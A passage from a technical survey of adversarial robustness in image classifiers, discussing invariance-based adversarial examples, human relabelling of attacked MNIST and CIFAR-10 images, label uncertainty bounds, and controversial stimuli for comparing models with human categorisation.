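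Better evidence comes from comparing networks that differ only in their training. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with PGD, using ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets had higher robust accuracy but matched the human labels for the edited digits less often. A second series, trained on ℓ1 attacks and tested on the ℓ0 edits, showed the same trend. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, later repeated the comparison on 100 of the handmade digits. Their ordinary network matched the human label for 80.0% of them, and the same architecture matched it for 57.9% after adversarial training at 0.3.

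A network trained with a budget of 0.2 resisted ordinary attacks of size 0.3 on only 6% of digits. However, its invariance extended beyond that budget, and on edits of size 0.3 and 0.4 it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

### What the 87% certificate proves

A certified model makes the problem sharper, because there its stability is a matter of proof. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which comes with a proof based on how far each layer's outputs can move when every pixel moves by up to 0.4. The certificate establishes that for at least 87% of the test digits x, with dataset label y,

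f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4

The oracle O appears nowhere in this statement. It is a bound on constant-in-the-ball risk, which it limits to 13%.

On the 100 automated edits at 0.4, the network's label matched the original label 96% of the time and people's label 63% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 60%.) On the 50 handmade edits, it matched people's label only 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

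Both agreement figures are what we would expect from a model that never changes its answer. People changed the label of 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that kept every original label would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%. The network disagreed with people because it kept the original labels, as its makers had proved it would.

The 50 handmade edits started from random test digits, so they also give an estimate of the network's exact-in-the-ball risk, which is at least 88%, give or take about nine points because the sample is small. The same network has a risk of at most 13% under the other definition and probably more than 75% under this one. The two risks can differ by at most the share of images whose label an attacker can change, which at this budget is nearly the whole test set.

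Tramèr and colleagues describe their result as a break of the defence, though they accept that the proof is correct. The proof guarantees that the model gives every image in the ball around a certified digit the same label as the digit itself. The model is therefore wrong about any image in the ball that people read as a different digit, and finding such an image proves the error without running the model.

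### Features that are too robust

Training can produce a network that is wrong about this many images but still accurate on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a model in which the dataset contains a feature that predicts the label, survives large perturbations, and has little to do with what people see.

Each input in their model has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and the oracle uses only its sign:

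O(x) = sign(x₁)

The second feature, x₂, is larger. It equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise. In the world at large, k is big, so x₂ is almost useless for predicting the class. With k = 100, for example, it matches the class 50.5% of the time.

However, the people who build datasets leave out odd cases. In the model, this lowers k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class in 99% of the dataset, so a classifier that outputs sign(x₂) is 99% accurate on it, ignoring the small rate of labelling mistakes in the full model.

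Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99. Since x₂ is either +1 or −1, the attacker can shrink its magnitude to 0.01 but cannot reverse its sign, so the classifier's answer never changes. The feature that the oracle uses has a magnitude of only 1/2, so any change above 1/2 can reverse its sign.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the dataset | Robust accuracy at 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle under the worst perturbation |
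|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x₁), the oracle itself | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| sign(x₂) | 99% | 99% | 0% |

The last figure is zero because the attacker can always make sign(x₂) disagree with the correct label. If x₂ matches the class, reversing x₁ changes the correct label but not the classifier's output, and if x₂ does not match, the classifier is already wrong. A leaderboard that used this budget would rank sign(x₂) first and the perfect classifier last.

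The model also contains many weak features, x₃ to x_{d+2}, each with a mean of only z/√d. An ordinary classifier adds them up because together they help predict the noisy labels, but an attacker can reverse them all with a perturbation of order 1/√d. They represent the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found. Standard training therefore makes the classifier too sensitive, while robust training with too large a perturbation budget can make it too invariant.

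In MNIST, the number of pixels with a value above 1/2 is a plausible counterpart of x₂. This count is a weak predictor of whether something is an 8 in general, since people write with thick and thin pens, but it is a fairly good predictor in MNIST. Changing pixels by 0.4 also has little effect on the count, because most pixels are close to 0 or 1 and would stay on the same side of 1/2.

The 2019 preprint gives an even simpler case, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Almost no perturbation below 0.5 affects it. But if someone adds strokes at a strength just under 0.5 to turn a 1 into a 4, people see a 4, while the rounding erases the strokes and the classifier still labels the image a 1.

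Neither the training set nor the test set of MNIST would reveal such a classifier's mistakes. MNIST's makers centred and straightened the digits, and nearly all the pixels are black or white. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset collected this way would not contain their edited digits.

### Simple digits, large budgets and handmade images

The researchers concede that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They say they used it because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust models. They predict that other datasets will show the same trade-off once models for them become robust enough, but their MNIST study does not test this.

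In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) looked at attacked CIFAR-10 images at several ℓ∞ budgets. They judged that attacks at 8/255 leave the label unchanged, that some at 16/255 partly change it, and that attacks at 32/255 often replace it. Low-contrast images changed at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, so no single budget is right for the whole dataset. These judgments are the researchers' own impressions of example images rather than a panel's, and Bartoldson and colleagues' tests on people cast doubt on the claim about 8/255. But other researchers had already trained CIFAR-10 defences at 32/255, where the risk of changing the true label is clear.

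The guaranteed errors at a budget of 0.4 are largely due to the size of the budget rather than to adversarial training itself. A model that is stable only within a ball where people's label never changes makes no invariance-based errors in that ball. But 0.3 was a standard budget for MNIST, and people changed their answer on about a fifth of the edits at that budget.

Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that even conservative budgets do harm, because networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than undefended networks did. But the edits in that test had sizes of 0.3 and 0.4, several times the networks' budgets. The result shows a side effect of adversarial training on images far outside those budgets, which is a weaker criticism than showing errors inside the region where the model is supposed to be reliable.

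There is also some theoretical support for small budgets. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two-class problems in which the classifier can be any function. They compare the best classifier against an attacker with budget ε to the Bayes classifier, which always picks the most probable label. They prove that the greatest distance between the two decision boundaries is at most of order ε if the Bayes boundary is regular enough, and of order √ε otherwise. Robust training with a small budget therefore need not distort the boundary much. However, the Bayes classifier picks the most probable label in the data, and the problem in the two-feature model comes from images that the data leave out.

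The 88% figure comes from digits that a researcher deliberately altered by hand. This makes no difference for a certificate, which covers every image in the ball, including those a person altered. The panel that relabelled the digits had no part in altering them. The gap between 88% by hand and 37% by program is mostly due to a weak program, so the automated figures underestimate how many digits an attacker could change. The deliberate alteration matters more for estimating how often a deployed model would meet such images, because the study provides no evidence about that.

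### Training against both kinds of example

In the two-feature model, a trainer who knows that x₂ should not matter can remedy the problem by randomising x₂ in the training data, which forces the classifier to rely on x₁. The equivalent for digits is data augmentation, or training on altered copies whose label is certain to stay the same. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts a digit, then adds an ℓ∞ perturbation.

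High robust accuracy became harder to reach as the budget grew, which is desirable because it is the wrong target at large budgets. The networks trained with augmentation also agreed with people about the edited digits more often than those trained without it. At large budgets, however, they still did worse than an undefended network.

A more direct approach is to put invariance-based examples into the training set. Rauter and colleagues generated 500 of them with Tramèr and colleagues' program and had ten people label each one. They then tested each network on ordinary digits, PGD attacks at 0.3, and the handmade edits.

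| Training | Ordinary digits | PGD attacks | Handmade edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on one kind after the other made the network forget much of what it had learned first. Adversarial training had lowered accuracy on the handmade edits by 22 points. Training on both kinds at once recovered about 13 of those points but lowered accuracy against PGD by about 10. Results fluctuated during training, and at one moment the network reached 87% against PGD and 76% on the handmade edits, but choosing the best moment after seeing the test scores overstates how well the method works. No version matched the ordinary network's 80% on the handmade edits.

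The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues used the program's labels instead, the standard network's accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%. This kind of training is expensive to scale up because several people need to look at every example. The trial was also small, with 500 examples for a single dataset.

Addepalli and colleagues tried to address this problem on CIFAR-10 without human judgments. Raising the perturbation limit in ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 had reduced one network's accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%. They attributed the drop to examples such as a frog that had come to look partly like a deer but was still labelled "frog". Their method alternates between two kinds of perturbed image. For the first kind, the attack also keeps the LPIPS distance small, so that the image should still look the same, and the network is trained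 to keep its answer. For the second kind, the attack can change the image's appearance, and the network is trained to give a mixture of its answers for the original and for a perturbed version.

Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 80%, and robust accuracy at the standard 8/255 budget rose from 49.9% for the best earlier method to 50.9%. But for the second kind of example, the method uses the network's own predictions in place of human judgment. Addepalli and colleagues did not use a human panel to check whether the trained network agrees with people about the pictures that change.

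Work on certified training still uses the original labels. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy on MNIST and other datasets. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares methods on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, finds that several reach almost the same results, and suggests that they have hit a performance barrier. Judging by the automated edits, a classifier that agreed with people on every image within that budget could score at most 79% on that benchmark, so scoring higher requires keeping some labels that people would change.

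## How human labels limit measured robustness on CIFAR-10

The standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is a tenth of the MNIST budget at which people relabelled about a fifth of the edited digits. Even this smaller budget can change how people label an image, though most researchers assume that it can't. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the attacked images that the leading model misclassified, and found that people could no longer recognise the original class in more than a quarter of them.

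### 727 invalid images

Under AutoAttack, their model keeps the original label on 7,371 of the 10,000 test pictures, a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and fails on the other 2,629. Three members of the research team labelled those attacked pictures at their own pace, choosing one of the ten class names and marking each answer as low or high confidence. They then labelled the unaltered versions. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures as a fourth participant.

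An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four participants named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 pictures were valid. The other 727 were *invalid adversarial images*, which people could no longer recognise as their original class. For about 284 of the invalid images (39%), the model's label matched the wrong class that most participants chose. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because the attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog. The rest are ambiguous and show no clear object.

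The researchers then recalculated the model's score without the invalid images and estimated how well a person would do on the same test. The human counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Correct | Out of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7,371 | 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Average person | 7,371 + 1,675 | 10,000 | 90.46% |
| GPT-4 | 7,371 + 1,160 | 10,000 | 85.31% |
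| Model, invalid images removed | 7,371 | 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Average person, invalid images removed | 7,371 + 1,574 | 9,273 | 96.46% |

The two rows for people imply that the average person named the original class for 83% of the valid images but only 14% of the invalid ones, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Removing the invalid images raises the model's score by 5.8 points, about twice its lead over the previous record (71.07%). The model still holds the record on RobustBench. The runner-up, *MeanSparse* (2024), is the same trained network with an added operation that smooths out small variations in its internal features. The operation raised accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack from 76.36% to 78.21%, but a stronger attack that approximates gradients through the operation lowered MeanSparse's leaderboard score.

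### How much of the human shortfall the attack caused

With 90.46% accuracy, the average person got 954 pictures wrong. The attack did not cause all of those errors, because people also got some of the unaltered versions wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues report that average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered ones, which could mean 25 percentage points or a quarter of the accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

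People correctly labeled 63.7% of the attacked images (1,675 of 2,629). If the attack lowered their accuracy by 25 percentage points, they were right on 88.7% of the unaltered versions and missed about 297. If it lowered their accuracy by a quarter, they were right on 84.9% and missed about 396. The attack therefore added between 558 and 657 errors, which account for 5.6 to 6.6 of the 9.5 percentage points that people lost. Excluding the errors people would have made without the attack, the ceiling would be about 94%.

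Unsurprisingly, people struggled with some of the unaltered versions. The model's accuracy on unaltered pictures is 93.68%, so it had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 pictures before any attack, and such pictures tend to be hard for people too. The rule for invalid images ignores the unaltered versions, so some of the 727 may have been blurred or mislabelled from the start.

The estimate also assumes that people would label the other 7,371 attacked pictures perfectly. Participants in CIFAR-10H, the earlier collection of about fifty votes per test picture, disagreed with the original label 5% of the time, which would be about 500 errors on the whole test set. If the three researchers were equally accurate, they would make another 100 to 200 errors on the pictures they did not see, and the human figure would fall to between 88.4% and 89.4%. This range does not include additional errors on any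 of those pictures that the attack changed enough to mislead people.

According to a footnote in the study, no attack was designed to fool the people who labeled the images. AutoAttack searched for perturbations that fool one particular network, and people were shown the results. An attack designed for people might fool them more often, so their 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy and is not comparable with the network's 73.71%. Likewise, GPT-4's 85.31% does not mean that it is more robust than the network. This does not affect the count of invalid images, because people only need to look at an image to check whether its label still fits.

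The count has other weaknesses. The panel was small, with three people and one AI model, and all three people belonged to the research team. The rule is also lenient, because an image counts as valid if one person confidently names the original class, even if the other two confidently name something else. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could check their estimates.

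### What the corrected score leaves out

The corrected score of 79.49% excludes every invalid image, as if none had a correct label. That suits the ambiguous images, but in the deceptive ones most people saw a definite class, and the model predicted the same one. On the judgment account, those predictions are correct. If the 284 deceptive images count as correct and the other 443 are removed as having no label, the score becomes 7,655 out of 9,557, or 80.1%.

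The correction also covers only the pictures on which the model failed. Some of the 7,371 successes may be invalid too, because the model kept an original label that people would no longer give. The corrected score still counts any such invariance-based errors as successes. Nobody checked these pictures, so the number of errors among them is unknown. If there were 200, removing them would lower the score only to 79.0%, while counting them as errors would lower it by about two points.

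Even the 80.1% would not measure exact-in-the-ball risk. AutoAttack stops after one successful perturbation per picture, and it searches for perturbations that make the model's answer differ from the original label, so it does not look for ones that change people's answer but not the model's.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping invalid images from the benchmark. But which images are invalid depends on the model, because AutoAttack computes a different perturbation for each one. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made for adversarially trained networks mislead people far more than those made for ordinary networks, so the share of invalid images may well grow as models become more robust. A fair comparison would need a new panel of human labelers for each model on the leaderboard.

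### The plateau near 90%

The human study was a response to a prediction. From more than 200 training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's loss on attacked test pictures. In its simplest form, for training pictures of perfect quality, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters in the network and D the number of training pictures, most of which came from image generators. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, so E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The fitted value was 0.48. To turn losses into accuracies, the researchers fitted a straight line to their trained models:

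accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

With L = 0.48, accuracy levels off at 89.8%, within one percentage point of the human estimate. The paper takes this as a sign that invalid images cause the plateau.

The two numbers agree less closely than they seem to. A second version of the formula gave E = 0.52, which puts the plateau at 86.8%. With pictures from one of the generators the researchers actually used, the fitted limit was 0.56, or 83.8%. The accuracies also come from a PGD attack, which gives results about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. The human estimate includes errors on unaltered pictures and would be lower without the assumption about the 7,371.

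The prediction also extrapolates far beyond existing models. On the fitted line, the record model's accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, and nobody has trained a model with a loss near 0.5. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time, compared with somewhat more than 10^21 operations to train the record model.

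A more basic problem with using invalid images to explain the plateau is that a network can give the original label even when people no longer see that class. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that networks, like people, must fail on such images except by chance, because the original class is no longer visible. But the certified MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested kept the original label on 96% of the edited digits, including many that people read as other digits. A CIFAR-10 network could do the same, since a picture of a cat that now looks like a dog still differs from the original by at most 8 steps per value. Its score would then rise above 90%, but the extra points would come from answers that people would reject.

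### Photographs of different classes lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, provide evidence that such a classifier exists. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture with a different label, and reported the smallest distance in each dataset. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

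| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Perturbation budget | Training distance as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

The closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes are 54 steps apart, almost seven times the budget. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels.

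Yang and colleagues call classes *r-separated* if any two members of different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove, much as Pal and colleagues did, that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust to perturbations of up to r. Their classifier finds the possible class member nearest to a new image and gives the image that member's class. For the CIFAR-10 training pictures, r is 0.106, or 27 steps, so perfect robust accuracy at 8 steps is possible in principle. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce accuracy, and they attribute the trade-off to current training methods.

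This is compatible with the invalid images, where 8 steps can be enough to change what people see even though the nearest picture of another class is at least 54 steps away. Yang and colleagues measured distances between pictures in the datasets, while the labelling oracle assigns a label, or "no label", to every possible image. The boundary where people stop seeing a cat runs through images that no dataset contains, so it can pass close to a photograph of a cat even if the nearest photograph of a dog is far away.

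The distance to the nearest dog is an upper limit on the distance to that boundary, because the dog has a different label. Suppose two CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes are 54 steps apart, and people agree with each picture's label. Averaging their pixel values gives an image at most 27 steps from each. People cannot give the average both labels, so at least one of the two pictures is within 27 steps of an image that people would label differently. The measurements don't establish whether the boundary is much closer than that.

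In MNIST, digits from different classes are at least 0.737 apart, but edits of size 0.3 changed what people read in about a fifth of the digits.

The ℓ∞ norm also makes large separations easy to get. It measures only the largest difference, so two CIFAR-10 pictures are 54 steps apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. Two photographs taken on different occasions will nearly always differ by more than that somewhere, even if they show the same kind of thing.

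Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns every picture the data source could produce, but their measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets. They note that some dogs may look like cats, but that such pictures are too rare to appear in clean test sets. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that a picture can be far from every other class and even farther from the rest of its own class. If a new cat is 0.30 from the nearest training dog and 0.35 from the nearest training cat, the classes are well separated, but the nearest-picture rule labels it a dog. The theorem avoids this error because its classifier is defined using every possible member of each class, and no real training set contains them all.

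The evidence on separation is compatible with the evidence on invalid images. A classifier could reach 100% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark by keeping every original label, even though people would disagree with it about the deceptive images. The human ceiling limits only the scores of classifiers that agree with people.

### Label noise during training

Adversarial training can produce invalid images too. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack used in training changed an image of a horse into one that people might take for a horse, a dog or a mixture of the two, but the training procedure still labelled it "horse".

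Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat such cases as ordinary labelling errors. They describe the true label of a picture as a set of probabilities, which a perturbation can shift without changing the most likely class. If perturbations lowered the probability of the original class from 100% to 90% in every picture, a tenth of the labels drawn from the new probabilities would differ from the originals. Keeping the original labels is therefore equivalent to mislabelling 10% of the training set, even though the original class is still the most likely one for every picture.

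They also prove a lower limit on this noise, under conditions on how smoothly the true probabilities vary. For small budgets its leading term is proportional to

ε · (1 − q)

where q is the average probability of the assigned labels before any perturbation. The guaranteed noise grows with the budget and is larger for datasets with many doubtful pictures. If every label is certain, q is 1 and the limit guarantees nothing. The votes in CIFAR-10H suggest a value of about 0.95 for the test pictures.

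Dong and colleagues use the idea to explain *robust overfitting*, the tendency of robust accuracy to peak during adversarial training and then fall. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the training procedure, they applied adversarial perturbations to 5,000 training images once, kept the original labels, and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network still overfitted with perturbations of 16/255. When they used random noise instead, which should not shift the labels, the network did not overfit even at 80/255.

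Their remedy is to train one network adversarially, then train a second on labels that mix the first network's probabilities with the original label. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training peaked at 47.35% accuracy against AutoAttack and ended at 41.42%, a drop of 5.93 points. With the new labels, accuracy peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%, a drop of 0.25 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the drop shrank from 5.04 points to 0.12.

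These results fit the explanation, but they do not show that human judgments had shifted, because no people labelled the perturbed pictures. Softer labels can help a network for other reasons. An earlier version of the technique reduced the CIFAR-10 drop to 2.43 points using fixed settings that nobody had chosen to match true label probabilities. The final test also scored both networks against the original labels.

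### Training at larger budgets

Addepalli and colleagues start from the same conflict but at twice the usual budget, where they expect it to be worse. They divide the ball around a picture x into two sets:

OI(x) = images in the ball with O(x̂) = O(x)

OS(x) = images in the ball with O(x̂) ≠ O(x)

The first set is *oracle-invariant* and the second is *oracle-sensitive*. Ideally, a model should keep its answer on the first set and change it to match people's answers on the second. There is no requirement for images without a label. This is close to the criterion used in exact-in-the-ball risk.

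Nobody can sort perturbed images into these sets during training, so oracle-aligned training generates each kind with a different attack. It trains the model to keep its answer when the LPIPS distance is small and to partly change it otherwise. The usual version of LPIPS, based on an ordinary network, could not distinguish the two kinds of image, but a version based on an adversarially trained network could.

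In testing, as in training, gradient attacks on a robust model at 16/255 often change the true label, so low accuracy against them may not be a fault in the model. At that budget, Addepalli and colleagues therefore rely on two gradient-free attacks that they judge mostly leave the label unchanged. With a large network, their method raised accuracy against these attacks to 35.31%, from 30.87% for the best earlier method, and accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 to 58.04%, from 56.17%. The improvement was larger on high-contrast images, whose labels are harder to change.

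One of their comparisons shows how the usual score can mislead. They removed both parts of the method that were meant to respect people's labels, so the model learned only to give the same answer throughout the ball. Accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 24.93%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 80.24% to 77.16%. A leaderboard at that budget would have ranked this version higher, even though its training took no account of the oracle.

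The method uses standard adversarial training up to 12/255, assuming that perturbations below that size do not change people's labels. The 727 invalid images at 8/255 are evidence against that assumption, though they came from an attack on a much more robust model. The model's robustness matters because, in a simplified two-class task that Addepalli and colleagues analyse, attacks on a robust classifier have to alter the features that determine the true label. An assumption that was reasonable for the models of 2022 may therefore be false for more robust models at the same perturbation budget.

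### Label uncertainty

People's votes on unaltered pictures also allow an estimate of how robust any classifier could be. Zhang and Evans begin with a score for how far the votes on a picture depart from its assigned label. If p(c) is the share of votes for the assigned label c, and p(y′) the share for another class y′, the *label uncertainty* is

LU = 1 − p(c) + max over y′ ≠ c of p(y′)

If 70% of people choose a picture's assigned label and 25% choose the runner-up, the score is 1 − 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.55. The score is 0 if everyone chooses the assigned label, 1 if another class ties with it, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other class. More than 80% of CIFAR-10's test pictures score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7.

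Models tend to misclassify the pictures that people disagree about. For the leading robust models of the time, the average label uncertainty of misclassified pictures was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. As a model's accuracy improved during training, the average label uncertainty of the pictures it still misclassified rose.

Zhang and Evans used this pattern to strengthen the concentration theorem, which limits robustness by asking how little a region of errors can grow when one adds everything within the attacker's reach. The plain version considers any region E that covers at least a share α of the inputs. They require the region to be uncertain as well:

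minimise μ(E_ε) subject to μ(E) ≥ α and LU(E) ≥ γ

Here μ(E_ε) is the share of inputs within ε of the region E, LU(E) is the region's average label uncertainty, and γ is a threshold. The smallest value of μ(E_ε) is a lower bound on the exact-in-the-ball risk of every classifier whose error rate is at least α and whose errors have an average label uncertainty of at least γ. Adding the label uncertainty condition can only raise this minimum, which can only lower the upper bound on robustness.

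A numerical version of their example with two Gaussian clusters shows what the condition excludes. Suppose the clusters are equally common, have a standard deviation of 1, and are centred at −2 and 2 on a line, with the class boundary at 0. A classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.5. If the errors all lie at the far edge of the left cluster, below −3.28, the attacker can reach them from 10.9% of inputs. If they lie in a band around the boundary, between −0.425 and 0.425, the attacker can reach them from 14.0%.

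Without a condition on label uncertainty, the theorem must allow for the first case, where errors lie at the far edge. The condition rules that case out because labels there are practically certain. Errors near the boundary satisfy the condition because both classes are plausible there.

### The ceiling with label uncertainty

To apply this to CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans set γ to 0.17, the lower end of the range for existing models. They built candidate error regions from boxes (for ℓ∞) or balls (for ℓ2) around test images, used half of the test set to search for the region that grew least, and measured that region's growth on the other half.

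| Error rate on unaltered pictures | Budget | Ceiling without labels | Ceiling with label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | ℓ∞ 8/255 | about 90% | about 82% |
| 5% | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| 5% | ℓ∞ 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| 5% | ℓ2 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 5% | ℓ2 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

The best model at the time had an error rate of about 8% and a robust accuracy of 66%, so it was 34 points short of perfect. By these estimates, 8 of those points come from its ordinary errors, about 2 from concentration, and another 8 from its errors falling on uncertain pictures. The remaining 16 have some other cause.

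The effect of the labels depends heavily on the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, the labels lower the ceiling by little more than one point at the usual ℓ∞ budget, about as much as results vary between repeated trials. The current record model's error rate of 6.32% is between the two cases, and its robust accuracy of 73.71% is below both ceilings.

The threshold is the weakest part of the argument. Zhang and Evans took it from the errors of existing models, so the ceiling applies only to classifiers that make similar errors. A new kind of model might make its mistakes on pictures that nearly everyone labels the same way, and the lower ceiling would not apply to it. Zhang and Evans can reply that better models make a larger share of their errors on uncertain pictures. That is a good reason to expect the next few models to make similar errors, but it does not show that every possible model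 must.

The ceilings for error rates of 5% and 8% would also not apply to a classifier that always gave the most common human answer, because its error rate would be less than about 2%. Its only errors would be on pictures where most people reject the dataset's label, and those pictures have very high label uncertainty.

The true ceiling could also be higher than the estimate if the search for the region that grows least missed a better one. The estimates use no judgments of perturbed images, since the CIFAR-10H participants saw only unaltered ones. They therefore don't account for the 727 invalid images, many of which were probably easy to recognise before the attack.

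### Declining to answer

If a classifier makes many of its errors on images that people label differently, declining to label those images might raise its accuracy. Zhang and Evans tested this with an adversarially trained model. When the model skipped the 2% of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7, its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%.

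The gain is small because the model skipped only 200 pictures. Even if it had failed on all of them, skipping them could have raised robust accuracy only to 60.7%. Judging by the figures, it had withstood attacks on about 30 of the 200, or 15%, compared with almost 60% of the whole test set.

In this test, the model needed about fifty human votes on each picture to decide which pictures to skip. A classifier in use would have no votes on new pictures, so it would need to predict which ones people would disagree about. Zhang and Evans tried a method that finds likely label errors from a trained network's predictions. More than 30% of the pictures it flagged had a label uncertainty of zero, and at most a quarter had a label uncertainty above 0.5.

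## Whether robust models draw category boundaries where people do

Robust accuracy and certificates describe a model's answers within a small distance of test pictures. A model can be perfectly stable there and still disagree with people about images farther away. Agreement with people across images in general is a separate property:

agreement(f) = Pr over z [ f(z) = O(z) ]

Here f is the classifier, O is the labelling oracle, and z is an image from some wider collection. The result depends on the collection. Nearly all possible images look like static, which people would not label, so a researcher has to choose images that are unusual but still worth asking people about.

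The one-dimensional example, in which the oracle switches from class A to class B at 0, shows how a model can be robust without drawing the boundary where the oracle does. Suppose every test input is −1 or 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.4. A classifier that switches at −0.4 and one that switches at 0.4 both have perfect robust accuracy. But they disagree about every number in between, so one of them must be wrong about 0.2, and no test within the budget would reveal which.

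### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, search for images of this kind. A *controversial stimulus* is an image that two models confidently assign to different classes. If model A should see a 7 and model B a 3, the simplest version of the score is

score(x) = min { p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) }

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that model A gives to the label 7. The score is high only if both models are confident. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score.

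An ordinary adversarial attack depends on the correct label staying the same as the image changes. A search for images on which two models disagree does not, because at least one model must be wrong whenever their answers differ. People need to judge the image only once, after the search. They may reject both answers. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong".

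Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST models using 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each of the ten digits was present. Unlike the people who labeled CIFAR-10H, they could indicate that no label applied, by giving every digit 0%. Sixty people took part in a similar experiment with seven CIFAR-10 models.

No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did. On MNIST, the best predictor was ABS, the model that learns what each class of digit looks like. Tramèr and colleagues had measured its robust accuracy at only 8% for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A network with ℓ∞ adversarial training, the method that scored 92% on that test, predicted people's ratings significantly worse than ABS did. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks predicted ratings better than ordinary networks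 but worse than a hybrid that learns both to classify pictures and to model what pictures look like.

The models' ranking also depended on which images were used. On ordinary digits alone, ABS predicted people's ratings less well than the networks that learn only to classify.

Many of the controversial images were unrecognizable to people, especially those made with pairs of ordinary networks. Such an image shows that both models' confidence is unwarranted, but not where people would draw the line between a 3 and a 7.

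### Four robust ImageNet models and 60 people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested that boundary directly by making controversial images that contain object-like forms. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet models, whose accuracy against AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

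Instead of changing pixels, the researchers changed the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The inputs were 128 numbers that vary the picture and two that set the mixture of two classes, A and B. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards those with the lowest value of

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to their assigned classes. The value approaches zero only if the first model is confident of A and the second is confident of B.

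The study used eight classes, four of animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four of vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). The classes form 56 ordered pairs, and the four models form six pairs. For each combination of a class pair and a model pair, the researchers ran the search at least eight times and kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

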